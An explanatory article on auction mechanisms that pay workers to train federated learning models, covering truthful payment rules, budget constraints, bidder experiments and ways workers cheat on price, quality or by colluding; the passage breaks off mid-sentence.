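# Truthful Bidding and Collusion in Auctions That Pay for Distributed Machine Learning

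## How auctions pay for distributed learning

Distributed learning means training one machine learning model across many separate computers. These computers often belong to different people or organisations, who use electricity and time and give up some privacy to train a model for somebody else, and want payment in return. Papers commonly propose an auction to decide who takes part and how much they are paid. The workers, also called clients, edge nodes or data owners, have the data and the machines, and each states a price. The task publisher, who wants the model, picks some of the workers and pays them by a rule announced beforehand.

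Workers can cheat in these auctions. A worker that expects to win anyway may overstate its costs, another may promise good data but deliver bad data, and several may agree on what to bid.

### One round of training, and what it costs

Most of these auctions serve federated learning, a form of distributed learning in which each worker keeps its data and sends back only changes to the model. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to about 2016, when Google wanted phones to improve a shared keyboard model while the typing stayed on the phone.

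*Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) divides training into three steps. The publisher's server sends out the current model, which is a long list of numbers. Each worker trains its copy on its own data, which changes the numbers slightly, and uploads the result. The server combines the uploads, most simply by averaging them, and sends out the new model. The last two steps repeat until the model is accurate enough. The server usually waits for every upload before starting the next round, so one slow worker delays the rest.

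A worker's obvious costs are computing and communication. These can be close to zero on a phone, because the large production systems train only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. They are higher for a clinic that has to buy hardware and pay an engineer.

Workers also bear a less obvious cost, the loss of privacy. They keep their raw data, but Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy as Commodity*, point to attacks that reconstruct training examples with high fidelity from the updates workers upload. A worker can protect itself by adding random noise to its update, but the noise makes the update less useful. The privacy budget, written ε (epsilon), measures this tradeoff, with a smaller ε meaning more noise and better protection. Sun and colleagues give each worker a private value v, the money it would want per unit of ε, and set its privacy cost at v × ε. A worker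 with v = $5 that trains at ε = 2 therefore bears a privacy cost of $10.

The publisher does not know what a worker pays for electricity, what else the machine could be doing, or how much its owner minds exposing private information. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, note that the server also lacks direct knowledge of workers' computing power, data quality and data distribution. Some of this information is hidden by design, because federated learning is meant to keep anyone else from seeing a worker's data. A publisher that names a price therefore has to guess, and may attract no workers or pay more than it needs to. An auction is a way to get the information from the workers instead.

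### The reverse auction

In an ordinary auction buyers compete for a thing. In a reverse auction (also called a procurement auction) one buyer wants something and sellers compete to provide it, with low prices winning. Applied to federated learning it runs like this:

1. The task publisher announces the task: the model, the kind of data, the deadline, perhaps a budget.
2. Each worker sends a sealed bid, meaning a price that the other workers cannot see. Many designs also ask for a description of what the worker offers, such as the amount of data or the speed of its processor.
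3. The auctioneer, often the publisher itself, applies the announced rule to choose the winners and work out what each will get.
4. The winners train the model, round after round.
5. The publisher pays them. Some designs settle the amount before training starts and others wait for measured results.

A worker's profit is its payment minus its cost, and a worker that loses earns zero. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) count communication and computing as the cost in *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning*, while Sun and colleagues count privacy. The auction works the same way if a worker's cost is the sum of all three.

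In this example, five workers, A to E, could help train a model. Their real costs for the whole task are $20, $30, $40, $50 and $70. The publisher wants three of them, has $180 to spend, and for now treats their data as equally useful. If everybody bids honestly, A, B and C win.

Paying each winner exactly what it asked for is a bad option for the publisher because it gives every worker a reason to ask for more than its cost. C, with a cost of $40, earns nothing from an honest bid, but a bid of $49 would still beat D and bring a profit of $9. How much more each worker asks for depends on its guess about the others' bids, and a wrong guess can keep a cheaper worker from winning. If A bids $55, the winners are B, C and D, whose real costs add up to $120, when A, B and C could have done the work for $90.

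Designers mostly agree on the properties they want an auction rule to have, and the surveys by Tu and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues list largely the same ones.

| Property | What it requires | With the five workers |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Bidding one's real cost is a best choice, whatever the others bid | C cannot earn more by bidding $49 than by bidding $40 |
| No loss for honest workers ("individual rationality") | An honest winner's payment covers its cost | C gets at least $40 |
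| Staying within budget | Payments add up to no more than the publisher's limit | Three payments of $50 make $150, which is under $180 |
| Quick computation | The running time grows moderately as bidders join | The auctioneer sorts five prices and stops |
| Low total cost ("social cost") | The winners' real costs add up to as little as possible | A, B and C cost $90 together, and no other three cost less |

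Truthfulness is the most important property because the others depend on it. A publisher cannot pick the cheapest team, or know that it has covered anyone's costs, unless bidders report their true costs. The standard way to get truthful bids is to pay each winner its critical price, the highest bid with which it would still have won, which here is $50 each for A, B and C. The publisher then spends $150 on work that costs $90. That is a steep premium, but the publisher could not have paid only $90, because bidders who are paid what they bid will bid more than their costs.

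If all workers are equally useful, an auction can find the best team quickly by sorting the bids. When workers differ in value and the budget is tight, finding the best team exactly can require comparing a great many combinations. A pool of 100 workers, for example, contains about 3 × 10²⁵ different teams of 30. Most designs therefore rank workers by value for money and choose from the top of the list, accepting a team that may be somewhat worse than the best one.

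Both surveys add fairness to the list. Tang and colleagues also include collusion resistance, which is much harder to achieve and means that no group of participants can profit by acting together.

In a forward auction, several publishers bid for the same workers. In a double auction, both sides submit prices and the auctioneer matches them. In a combinatorial auction, the bids are for bundles, which suits a publisher that needs several kinds of data together. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call the reverse auction the most common type in federated learning. Tang and colleagues found that the published reverse designs assume a single publisher facing many workers, so most results in this literature cover only that case. They count this as a limitation because publishers in a practical marketplace would compete for workers, and they are probably right. A worker with a second customer can turn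 down a low price, and what it could earn elsewhere becomes part of its cost.

### Three ways for workers to cheat

A worker can state a false price. Truthful payment rules are designed to prevent this, and the theory behind them is well developed for a single round with one buyer.

A worker can also make a false claim about quality. Tu and colleagues describe schemes in which workers report how much data or computing power they contribute, which makes it easy to exaggerate. For this reason, Sun and colleagues need two separate conditions, one that makes it best for a worker to report its real v and another that makes it best to report its real ε. Some workers do no training at all. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya report that such free riders send back the model they received, sometimes with a little noise added, or subtract one round's model from the next and submit the difference as their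 own update. Training usually still converges, though to a worse model, so the publisher may not notice that it has paid for nothing. A price rule cannot catch this, because a worker can report its price honestly and still not do the work.

Finally, workers can coordinate their bids. Truthfulness is defined for one worker at a time, with everybody else's bids held fixed, so it doesn't rule out agreements between workers. For example, D, who is going to lose anyway, might agree to bid higher as a favour to A. The winners may then be able to collect more, and they can pay D a share. Economists call such a group a bidding ring. Sun and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that workers act independently and that a trusted broker runs the auction. They acknowledge that a group could coordinate its bids to inflate payments, and they leave the remedy to future work.

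The three can combine, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

### How much of this is in use

As of late 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of a federated learning task that hired and paid its workers through a price auction, though the parts of the idea exist separately.

Federated learning is widely used. Google has trained more than thirty language models for its phone keyboard this way with formal privacy guarantees, and Apple and Meta also run federated learning in production. Whether a phone takes part depends on its owner's settings and whether it is plugged in, not on bids.

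*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) provides the best evidence on organisations. It draws on interviews, held between May and September 2025, with 21 people who had experience of such projects. Every project ran inside an established relationship under a legal contract, and every deployment had a single trusted coordinator. Neither the participating organisations nor the companies that supply the software actively considered the incentive mechanisms in the research literature. Their cruder solution was to team up with organisations of about the same size, ask each for about the same contribution, and share the finished model as payment. Kuo and colleagues write that data marketplaces for federated learning do not yet exist in practice, and one researcher, discussing how a user would bid, said "that kind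 of a platform, I don't think it exists." Four interviewees wanted such a marketplace.

Twenty-one interviews is a small sample, and it covers only collaborations between organisations, but newer work is consistent with the interviews. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports on federated training of a language model across three US nuclear security laboratories and on fine-tuning across four Department of Energy supercomputers. All of these facilities belong to that department. *A Lifecycle Cost Analysis of Smart-Contract-Coordinated Federated Learning Marketplaces* (2026) measures the running costs of a marketplace whose rules are written into programs on a blockchain, but still says that researchers "have begun exploring" such markets. Tang and colleagues do name one auction system that is online, in a footnote, but only as a possible example.

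Systems that pay for distributed training without an auction are further along. Bittensor is a cryptocurrency network that former Google engineer Jacob Steeves founded in 2019, and Fortune (2025) describes it as an attempt to repurpose Bitcoin's mechanics for AI. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join, and the network paid contributors in tokens with real market value. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) scaled the method up to 72 billion parameters, and the resulting model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model trained in a conventional data centre.

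Participants in these runs do not submit prices. A validator, a computer that checks the others, applies a worker's update to the model and measures how much the model's error falls on a small batch of text. It also checks whether the update helps more on the data it assigned to that worker than on other data. If not, it gives a negative score, because that suggests copying. The scores determine whose updates count. The worker knows its own cost and can leave if the tokens do not cover it.

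Price auctions that don't involve distributed learning also operate today in the rental of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. On the Akash marketplace, independent providers bid on each job, and the customer sees every bid, picks one, and pays that rate. Rates ran from about $0.16 to $2.73 per GPU-hour on November 25, 2026, according to Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing*. Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, puts all spending on computing in Akash's history at only $5 million. In August 2026 another marketplace, Fluence, announced auctions for whole clusters in which customers compete when chips are scarce and providers compete when chips are plentiful, as Fortune (2026) reported.

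Targon, Manifold's GPU service, most closely resembles the five-worker example. *Targon v6.2.1* (2025) introduced an auction in which machine owners state an hourly price and the service pays them their asking prices, lowest first, until a fixed budget runs out. In Manifold's example, the budget is $10 and seven owners ask for between $2.35 and $2.80. The four lowest, at $2.35, $2.40, $2.45 and $2.50, use up $9.70, and the other three split the remaining 30 cents.

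The auction may not produce the true market prices that Manifold claims. By Manifold's own numbers, the owner who asked for $2.35 could have asked for $2.59, still fitted within the $10, and earned 24 cents more. An owner who works that out will stop asking for only what the machine costs to run.

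## Payment rules that make the true cost the best bid

The machine owner on Targon who could have asked for $2.59 instead of $2.35 faces the usual tradeoff in a pay-as-bid auction, where each winner gets the price it asked for. Bidding further above cost raises the profit from winning but lowers the chance of getting the work.

In simple cases there is a formula for the best margin. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, give it for a sale. If N people bid, and their values for the object spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, a bidder who values it at x should bid x(N − 1)/N. This is the best bid as long as the others use the same formula and everybody cares only about average profit. For a publisher buying one job from workers whose costs spread evenly between $0 and $100, the mirror image is:

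bid = cost + (100 − cost) / N

With five workers, one whose cost is $40 should bid $52, which wins about 13% of the time and earns $1.56 on average. A bid of $60 would win only 6% of the time and earn $1.25 on average, while an honest bid of $40 would win 32% of the time but earn nothing. With ten workers, the best bid falls to $46, which is $6 above cost instead of $12.

If every worker did this, the lowest-cost worker would still make the lowest bid, because all the margins come from the same formula. The revenue-equivalence theorem, which Kagel and Levin take as their starting point, implies that the publisher would also pay the same on average as under a truthful rule. But each worker would need to know the number of rivals and the range of their costs, which a truthful rule makes unnecessary. A hospital bidding against phones and rented servers has little idea of either.

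### Myerson's two conditions

The economist Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 which rules are truthful. Singer (2010), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, states the result for a buyer facing sellers who each have one private cost and who get nothing if they lose. Such a rule is truthful if it meets both of these conditions, and only then:

- A lower bid never turns a win into a loss, as long as the other bids stay the same. (Economists call such a selection rule monotone.)
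- Each winner gets its critical price.

The proof that these conditions are enough takes four steps.

1. Fix everybody else's bids. Because a lower bid never hurts, there is a single cutoff for the remaining worker, which wins with any bid below the cutoff and loses with any bid above it. The cutoff is its critical price.
2. If the worker wins, it gets the cutoff, whichever winning bid it made. Its bid therefore affects whether it wins but not how much it gets.
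3. If its cost is below the cutoff, winning is profitable. The honest bid wins, and no other bid earns more.
4. If its cost is above the cutoff, winning would lose money. The honest bid loses the auction and earns zero, which is the best result available.

The publisher will hire three of the five workers, whose costs are $20, $30, $40, $50 and $70. If the others bid honestly, C's cutoff is $50, because above that D would take its place. C gets $50 whether it bids $30, $40 or $49, and gets nothing if it bids $51. D's cutoff is $40. D could push C out by bidding $39, but it would then get $40 for work that costs it $50. The four steps hold whatever the other workers bid, so a worker doesn't need to predict their bids.

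The conditions are also necessary. Under a truthful rule, if the other bids are fixed, a worker must receive the same payment for every winning bid. Otherwise, a worker whose honest bid brought a smaller payment would switch to a bid that brought a larger one. The worker wants the job if its cost is below this fixed price and doesn't want it if its cost is above, so the rule must select it in the first case and not in the second. Selection is therefore monotone and the price is critical. Once the publisher has chosen a selection rule, that rule determines what it must pay the workers.

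Some publishers may want to hire a worker for only part of the training. Eden, Goldner and colleagues (2026), in *From Welfare to Utility*, write Myerson's result in a form that covers this. Let x(z) be the share of the job that a worker gets if it bids z. The share must never rise as the bid rises, and a worker that bids c must get:

payment = c · x(c) + ∫ x(z) dz, with the integral running from c upwards

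Suppose a worker gets the whole job with any bid up to $30, half the job with a bid between $30 and $50, and nothing above that. If the whole job costs the worker $20, an honest bid earns a payment of 20 + 10 + (20 × ½) = $40 and a profit of $20. If the worker claims a cost of $35 instead, it gets half the job, which costs it $10, and is paid $25, for a profit of $15. When a worker gets either the whole job or nothing, the integral for a winner is the distance from its bid to the cutoff, so the winner is paid the cutoff, which is the critical price.

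### Buying from the cheapest team

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment is the best-known truthful rule. It applies when the auctioneer picks the team with the lowest total cost. The auctioneer pays each winner the cost of the cheapest team that could have done the work without that winner, minus the cost of the winning team's other members.

The auction chooses A, B and C from five workers. Without A, the cheapest team would be B, C and D, at $120. B and C together cost $70, so A receives the difference, $50. The same calculation gives $110 − $60 for B and $100 − $50 for C, so each of them also receives $50, the lowest losing bid.

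Under this rule, a worker's profit is the cost of the cheapest team without it, minus the real cost of the whole team that the auctioneer picks. The worker cannot influence the first amount, so it earns most when the auctioneer picks the cheapest team. An honest bid lets the auctioneer do so, which makes the rule truthful.

VCG payments differ between winners when some are harder to replace. Suppose the publisher needs at least one worker with medical images, and only C and E have any. The cheapest team is still A, B and C. Without C, the publisher would have to hire E, and the team would cost $120. C now gets $70, which is $120 minus the $50 combined cost of A and B, while A and B still get $50 each.

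The method needs the truly cheapest team, because if the auctioneer's choice is only approximate, a worker may do better by bidding falsely. In federated learning, finding the exact answer is often impractical. Zhou, Pang and colleagues, in *A Truthful Procurement Auction for Incentivizing Heterogeneous Clients in Federated Learning*, let each worker offer several combinations of price, available period, number of rounds and training accuracy. Even a simplified version of choosing and scheduling the cheapest workers is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Their auction repeatedly accepts the offer with the lowest average cost for the rounds not yet covered, and it pays critical prices. In their simulations, total cost stayed within 1.3 times the minimum. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Truthful Reverse Auction Mechanism for Federated Learning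 Utility Maximization Resource Allocation*, also combine an approximate choice with critical prices.

Myerson's result covers a bidder with one private number, so it does not directly apply to workers who make several offers. In general, setting a critical price separately for each offer does not stop a worker from overpricing one offer so that it wins with another that earns it more.

VCG payments can also far exceed the publisher's budget. If D's cost were $70, like E's, each winner would get $70, and the total of $210 would exceed the $180 budget even though the work costs $90. Singer gives an extreme case in which every seller has a low cost except one, whose cost equals the entire budget. VCG hires all the low-cost sellers and pays each the entire budget.

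### Staying within a budget

A budget makes the design circular, because the team the publisher can afford depends on the payments, and the payments depend on how the publisher chooses the team. *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* (2014) treats truthfulness under critical prices as trivial and focuses on proving that the payments stay within the budget.

Singer's solution is the proportional-share rule, in which no worker takes a larger share of the budget than its share of the team's value. Zhang, Wu and Pan (2022), in *Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint*, apply it with a worker's reputation as its value. The auctioneer proceeds as follows:

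1. It divides each bid by the worker's reputation and sorts the workers by this ratio, lowest first.
2. It goes down the list and adds the next worker if its ratio is at most the budget divided by the team's total reputation, counting the newcomer. It stops at the first worker that fails.
3. It sets a price per unit of reputation. This is the budget divided by the winners' total reputation, or the ratio of the first worker that failed, whichever is smaller.
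4. It pays each winner its reputation times that price.

Suppose the five workers now compete for a smaller task with a budget of $15, and they differ in reputation as well as cost. All of them bid honestly.

| Worker | Reputation | Cost and bid | Bid ÷ reputation | Budget ÷ total reputation with this worker | Result | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | $2.00 | 2 | 15 ÷ 1.0 = 15.00 | wins | $5.00 | $3.00 |
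| B | 0.8 | $2.40 | 3 | 15 ÷ 1.8 = 8.33 | wins | $4.00 | $1.60 |
| C | 0.5 | $2.00 | 4 | 15 ÷ 2.3 = 6.52 | wins | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| D | 0.8 | $4.00 | 5 | 15 ÷ 3.1 = 4.84 | loses | – | – |
| E | 0.5 | $4.00 | 8 | not reached | loses | – | – |

The price is $5 per unit of reputation, because D's ratio of 5 is smaller than 15 ÷ 2.3 = 6.52. The three payments add up to $11.50. The total can never exceed the budget, because the price is at most the budget divided by the winners' total reputation.

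A might bid $5.50 in the hope of getting more. Its ratio would then be 5.5, which puts it behind B, C and D. D now passes the test, because without A the team's total reputation is only 2.1 and the limit is 15 ÷ 2.1 = 7.14. When the auctioneer reaches A, the limit is 15 ÷ 3.1 = 4.84, so A fails. Any bid up to $5 would have kept A's place and earned it the same $5 payment, so A has given up a profit of $3.

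D might bid $3.80 to win. Its ratio falls to 4.75, just under the limit of 15 ÷ 3.1 = 4.84, so it wins. That limit is also the new price, so D gets 0.8 × 4.84 = $3.87 for work that costs it $4, a loss of about 13 cents. D's bid also lowers the price that A, B and C receive. A bidder that would otherwise lose can therefore reduce the winners' pay, which becomes important when bidders make agreements.

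Singer notes that the mechanism stops being truthful if it shares out the whole budget in proportion to reputation without accounting for the first loser. Suppose A's real cost were $5.50. If A bid honestly, it would lose, as before. If it bid $4.90 instead, it would win alongside B and C and collect 15 ÷ 2.3 = $6.52, a profit of about $1.

The publisher gives up some total reputation here in exchange for truthful bids. The five workers' costs add up to $14.40, so a publisher that knew them could hire all five for less than $15 and get a total reputation of 3.6. Under the proportional-share rule, it gets 2.3, or 64% of that, and leaves $3.50 unspent.

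Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Singer proved that, when all workers are equally valuable, the rule hires at least half as many as a publisher that knew their costs could, and that no truthful rule without random choices can guarantee more than half. For example, if the budget is $15 and each worker costs $8, the publisher can afford only one, say A. If A's cost then falls to $6, A must still win, and its critical price is still at least $8, so at most $7 is left, too little to hire anyone else. A publisher that knew the costs could have hired A and another worker for $14.

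When workers differ a lot in value, the plain rule can do much worse than half. Suppose one worker has a reputation of 0.01 and a cost of one cent, and another has a reputation of 1 and a cost of $15. The first has the better ratio and is hired first. The second then faces a limit of $15 ÷ 1.01 = $14.85 and is rejected, so the publisher gets a hundredth of the reputation it could have bought. For more general kinds of value, Singer's mechanism therefore chooses at random between hiring a team and giving the whole budget to the single most valuable worker. Zhang and colleagues use the plain rule, which is safer if no single worker costs a large part of the budget.

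Later research improved the guarantees. According to Eden and colleagues, the best known truthful rule without random choices secures at least a third of the possible value when workers differ, and no such rule can secure more than about 41%. Rules with random choices can guarantee one half, which is the best possible. When each worker's cost is a tiny part of the budget, as it would be in a large pool of phones, the best possible guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. These are worst-case figures, so a typical auction may do better.

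Eden and colleagues also question the goal of these rules, which treat money as worthless once the publisher has set it aside. A publisher may have other uses for the $3.50. If the goal is to maximize value minus payments, no truthful rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result without some knowledge of workers' likely costs. With that knowledge, a posted price, fixed before anyone bids, achieves at least a fifth of the best result.

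Zhang and colleagues cannot sort all the bids at the start because workers arrive during training. They split the workers into two groups by identity number and use the bids of one group to set the price limit for the other, so a worker's bid does not affect its own price limit. They prove that honest bidding is best only while enough budget remains.

They also simulated 30 workers, half with fully accurate data and the rest with labels that were 70%, 40% or 10% correct. Their auction filled 94% to 100% of its places with fully accurate workers, depending on the dataset. Choosing the lowest bids filled only 33% with them, fewer than choosing at random (48%). Part of the gap comes from the assumption that workers with worse data also ask for less, which is plausible. The simulated workers drew their bids from a fixed range and did not try to cheat, so only the proof supports the claim that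 the auction is truthful.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Myerson's result rests on premises that a market for distributed learning can easily violate.

1. Costs are private. Each worker knows its own cost, and nothing that another worker knows would change it. If nobody is sure how many rounds the model will need, a rival's low bid is news about everyone's cost, and the best bid is no longer obvious.
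2. A bid is one number. The auctioneer already knows everything else that matters, such as a worker's reputation. In some designs, such as the FMore auction, workers also state the resources they will contribute, and they can misstate those too. Zhou and colleagues define truthfulness for the price alone.
3. There is one round. A worker that expects to meet the same publisher next month may accept a loss today if its bid will raise later prices.
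4. The auctioneer is honest. With three of five workers, a publisher that invents a phantom bid of $41 cuts each winner's payment from $50 to $41.
5. Workers make no agreements. Zhang and colleagues simply assume that workers are independent and cannot collude.

Singer's rule also needs the budget and the workers' values to be public knowledge, and all the proofs assume that a worker cares only about its own profit.

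### How people bid when honesty is best

People may not find the best bid that the theorem identifies. Kagel and Levin tested this with second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins an object and pays the second-highest bid. This is the critical-price rule for a sale, so the best bid is the bidder's own value for the object. Students at the University of Houston bid in groups of five or ten. Each saw a private value between $0 and $28.30, and the winner kept the difference between their value and the price.

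Most of them bid too much. In groups of five, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 27% were within five cents of it. In groups of ten, the figures were 58% and 33%. The overbidding persisted, and only two of 21 students bid their exact value in at least the last five rounds. They did respond to the rules, though. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, about nine bids in ten were below the bidder's value, as theory predicts.

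Kagel and Levin offer two explanations for overbidding. The best strategy is hard to see, because a bidder has to ask what it gains from the auctions it wins only by overbidding. Bidders also learn slowly from experience, since winners lost money only about a quarter of the time and overbidding usually looked harmless.

More practice with the same format does not seem to stop overbidding. *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* reports that even experienced bidders overbid, though people who had first bid in an open auction with rising prices came closer to the honest strategy. Explaining the rule helps somewhat. In *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2020) ran a truthful auction of several units at once. Without advice, 20% of people bid truthfully, and 47% did so after the experimenters advised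 them about the auction's truthfulness.

Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) explains the difficulty by distinguishing truthful auctions from obviously truthful ones. In an obviously truthful auction, at the point where a bidder could first depart from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. Sealed-bid auctions with critical prices fail this test. C, whose cost is $40, might lose with an honest bid and might win $50 with a bid of $45. To see that the higher bid cannot help, C has to compare the two bids separately for every possible set of rival bids.

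A clock auction passes the test. The auctioneer starts at a high price, say $100, and lowers it steadily, and workers drop out whenever they like. E leaves at $70 and D at $50. Three workers remain, so the clock stops and each gets $50, the same as under sealed bids. At a price of $60, C can see that leaving brings zero, while staying until $40 cannot bring a loss. Li proved that, for hire-or-don't-hire decisions, obviously truthful auctions are essentially all clock auctions of some kind. The *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) later corrected a corner case.

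Li tested the idea on 144 people at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups bid in sealed second-price auctions and half in rising-clock auctions. Both formats should in theory give the same result, but people followed the honest strategy significantly more often with the clock. The same difference appeared in an unfamiliar version with a random surcharge and in a task without bidding, where people picked prizes in turn. It also lasted beyond the first five rounds. Some of the clock's advantage may come from bidders watching the price rise and rivals drop out, not from the logic of the choice.

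These experiments mostly tested sales, whereas a publisher is buying. If sellers made the same mistake as overbidding buyers, workers would ask for less than their cost and lose money, but sellers may behave differently. Ehrhart and Ott (2019), in *How the Auction Design Influences Procurement Prices*, assume that people want more money to give up a good than they would pay to get it, and compare a sealed-bid auction with three falling-clock auctions to see whether a buyer can exploit that gap. A truthful format also does not always save the buyer money. *An Experimental Investigation of Procurement Auctions with Asymmetric Sellers* compared first-price and second-price purchases from sellers with different ranges of cost, and first-price auctions produced lower prices for every mix of sellers. A publisher that cares more about its bill than about finding the cheapest workers might therefore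 reasonably prefer pay-as-bid.

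## False claims about quality, reputation records and payment after the work

Critical prices stop a worker from gaining by misstating its price, but not by misdescribing what it sells, because pay depends on the description too. Suppose that in the $15 task workers stated their own quality scores instead of carrying a reputation. D's real score is 0.8 and its cost is $4, so an honest D loses. If D claims 1.2 and still bids its real cost, its ratio of price to quality falls to 3.33 and it moves ahead of C. A, B, D and C then all win, at 15 ÷ 3.5 = $4.29 per unit of quality. D collects 1.2 × 4.29 = $5.14, a profit of $1.14, even though its price was truthful. The honest winners bear part of the cost, as A's payment drops from $5 to $4.29.

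Myerson's result covers only one private number per worker, so it doesn't apply when workers also report several others describing their data, processor and connection. The publisher can't inspect the data to check these reports. It can trust them, keep a record of each worker's past work, or withhold payment until it has measured the results.

### FMore: one score for quality and price

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FMore*, took workers at their word. Their workers are machines at the edge of a network, such as home gateways and laptops, which they call nodes. At the start of every training round the publisher's server announces a scoring rule. Each node then offers a bundle of resources and asks a price, and the K nodes with the highest scores win. The rule is

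score = s(q₁, …, qₘ) − p

where p is the price and the q's are amounts of data, computing power, bandwidth and so on. The publisher chooses the function s. It can add up resources that replace one another, such as two kinds of processor. It can take the smallest where a shortage of one makes the others useless, as with bandwidth and computing power. Or it can multiply them.

Zeng and colleagues give an example with five nodes and two resources, data (1,000 to 5,000 samples) and bandwidth (5 to 100 Mb). They rescale each resource to run from 0 to 1. A node's score is half the smaller of its two rescaled figures, minus its price.

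| Node | Data samples | Bandwidth | Price | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 85 Mb | 0.20 | 0.175 | wins |
| 2 | 3,000 | 35 Mb | 0.10 | 0.058 | loses |
| 3 | 3,500 | 75 Mb | 0.18 | 0.133 | loses |
| 4 | 5,000 | 85 Mb | 0.20 | 0.221 | wins |
| 5 | 5,000 | 100 Mb | 0.20 | 0.300 | wins |

Each of the three winners receives its asking price of 0.20. The paper lists the payments as 0.175, 0.221 and 0.300, but those are the scores. Zeng and colleagues use pay-as-bid for simplicity and note that a second-price version would also work.

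The theory of how much nodes should add to their cost starts from a result by the economist Yeon-Koo Che. A node with private cost parameter θ should first choose the quality that makes s(q) − c(q, θ) as large as possible, where c is its cost. This choice doesn't depend on the competition. Whatever score a node wants to reach, the cheapest way to get there is to add quality as long as each unit raises the score by more than it costs, and then to adjust the price. With one winner and N nodes, the best price is

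p = c(q, θ) + ∫ c_θ(q(t), t) · [(1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(θ))]^(N−1) dt

The integral runs from θ to the highest possible parameter. F(t) is the share of nodes with a parameter below t, and c_θ is the rate at which cost rises with the parameter.

Suppose the publisher scores q thousand samples at $20√q, supplying them costs a node $10 × θ × q, and θ is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The cheapest node (θ = 1) offers 1,000 samples at a cost of $10 and asks for $11.53 if there are five nodes, or $10.85 if there are ten. The most expensive node (θ = 2) offers 250 samples and asks for only its cost, $5. These bids are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each node does best by bidding this way if all the others do too. This is a weaker guarantee than truthfulness. FMore also assumes that nodes learn from past data how their rivals' costs are spread.

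Zeng and colleagues extend the formula to K winners, but their version appears to be wrong. It needs the probability that a node places among the top K, but their sum leaves out the binomial coefficients, so for each place it counts only one of the ways in which rivals can finish ahead. With three nodes and two winners, a node that has an even chance against each rival loses only if both beat it, so it wins 75% of the time, but their formula gives 50%. The error grows with the number of winners. With 100 nodes and 20 winners, as in their simulations, a node that is better than 90% of its rivals should add roughly ten times the margin that the formula recommends, if the nodes' potential scores are spread evenly. The error doesn't change the ranking of nodes, so the results about model accuracy probably hold, but the payments they report are less reliable.

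### The lie that FMore's proof leaves out

FMore's incentive-compatibility theorem is supposed to show that a node gains nothing by declaring false quality. The proof compares a node that declares its real quality with one that declares a lower quality and asks the same price. The second node gets a lower score and wins less often, so understating doesn't help it.

If a node declares more than it has, the inequality reverses, so its score and its chance of winning rise. Node 2 in the table could claim 5,000 samples and 100 Mb and ask for 0.30. Its score would be 0.200, enough to displace node 1, and it would collect three times its honest price for the 3,000 samples and 35 Mb it actually has.

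Zeng and colleagues assume that nodes are trustworthy in the sense "that they will provide what they bid", and suggest that a publisher can blacklist those that don't. They also set aside collusion and bidding under false names, but a blacklist does little to deter a node that can return under a new name. The assumption is mild for some resources, such as bandwidth, because a server can time an upload and detect a false claim in the first round. The amount and variety of a node's data are much harder to check, and those are the two resources that the simulations use.

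In the simulations, 100 nodes compete for 20 places in each round, and the score multiplies the size of a node's data by the share of categories it covers. Averaged over three sets of images and one of news headlines, FMore needed 51.3% fewer rounds to reach a given accuracy than ordinary federated learning, which picks nodes at random. The reduction ranged from 42% on pictures of clothing to 68% on the headlines. After 20 rounds on the headlines, FMore's model was right 60.4% of the time, against 40.6% with a fixed set of nodes. With 100 nodes competing instead of 50, FMore's model reached 84% accuracy in 28% fewer rounds.

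The second test used 31 real computers and a server to train a model to sort CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, into ten classes. With FMore, the model reached 59.9% accuracy after 20 rounds. Zeng and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 44.9% over random selection, which means random selection reached about 41%. The 20 rounds took 1,119 seconds, 38.4% less time than with random selection. FMore reached 50% accuracy in 8 rounds and 428 seconds, while random selection needed about 17 rounds and 1,553 seconds.

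These gains are believable, but most of them have little to do with the auction, because a server that trains on nodes with more data, more varied data and faster machines will get a better model sooner. The auction is meant to find those nodes when their owners have a reason to exaggerate, and neither test included a node that exaggerated. The 31 computers were in one cluster, connected by one switch, and belonged to the experimenters.

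### A reputation record and payment after the work

Jingwen Zhang, Yuezhou Wu and Rong Pan addressed FMore's gap most directly, in one auction from 2021 and two from 2022. All three replace the worker's claim about its quality with a reputation that the publisher computes. Tu and colleagues describe the 2021 design, RRAFL, as using reputation to stand in for data quality that nobody can observe directly. RRAFL ranks workers as the proportional-share rule does, but its pay per unit of reputation is the bid-to-reputation ratio of the first worker not selected. One of the 2022 designs pays after the work. The other is an online auction, in which workers arrive during training, and it takes its reputation score from the first.

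It measures each worker's contribution, giving more weight to samples that are hard to classify. This makes sense because almost any model gets the easy ones right, so they hardly separate a good worker from a poor one. The contribution and a trust score feed into the worker's reputation, which is easy to lose and slow to recover. When training ends, each winner gets the smaller of two amounts:

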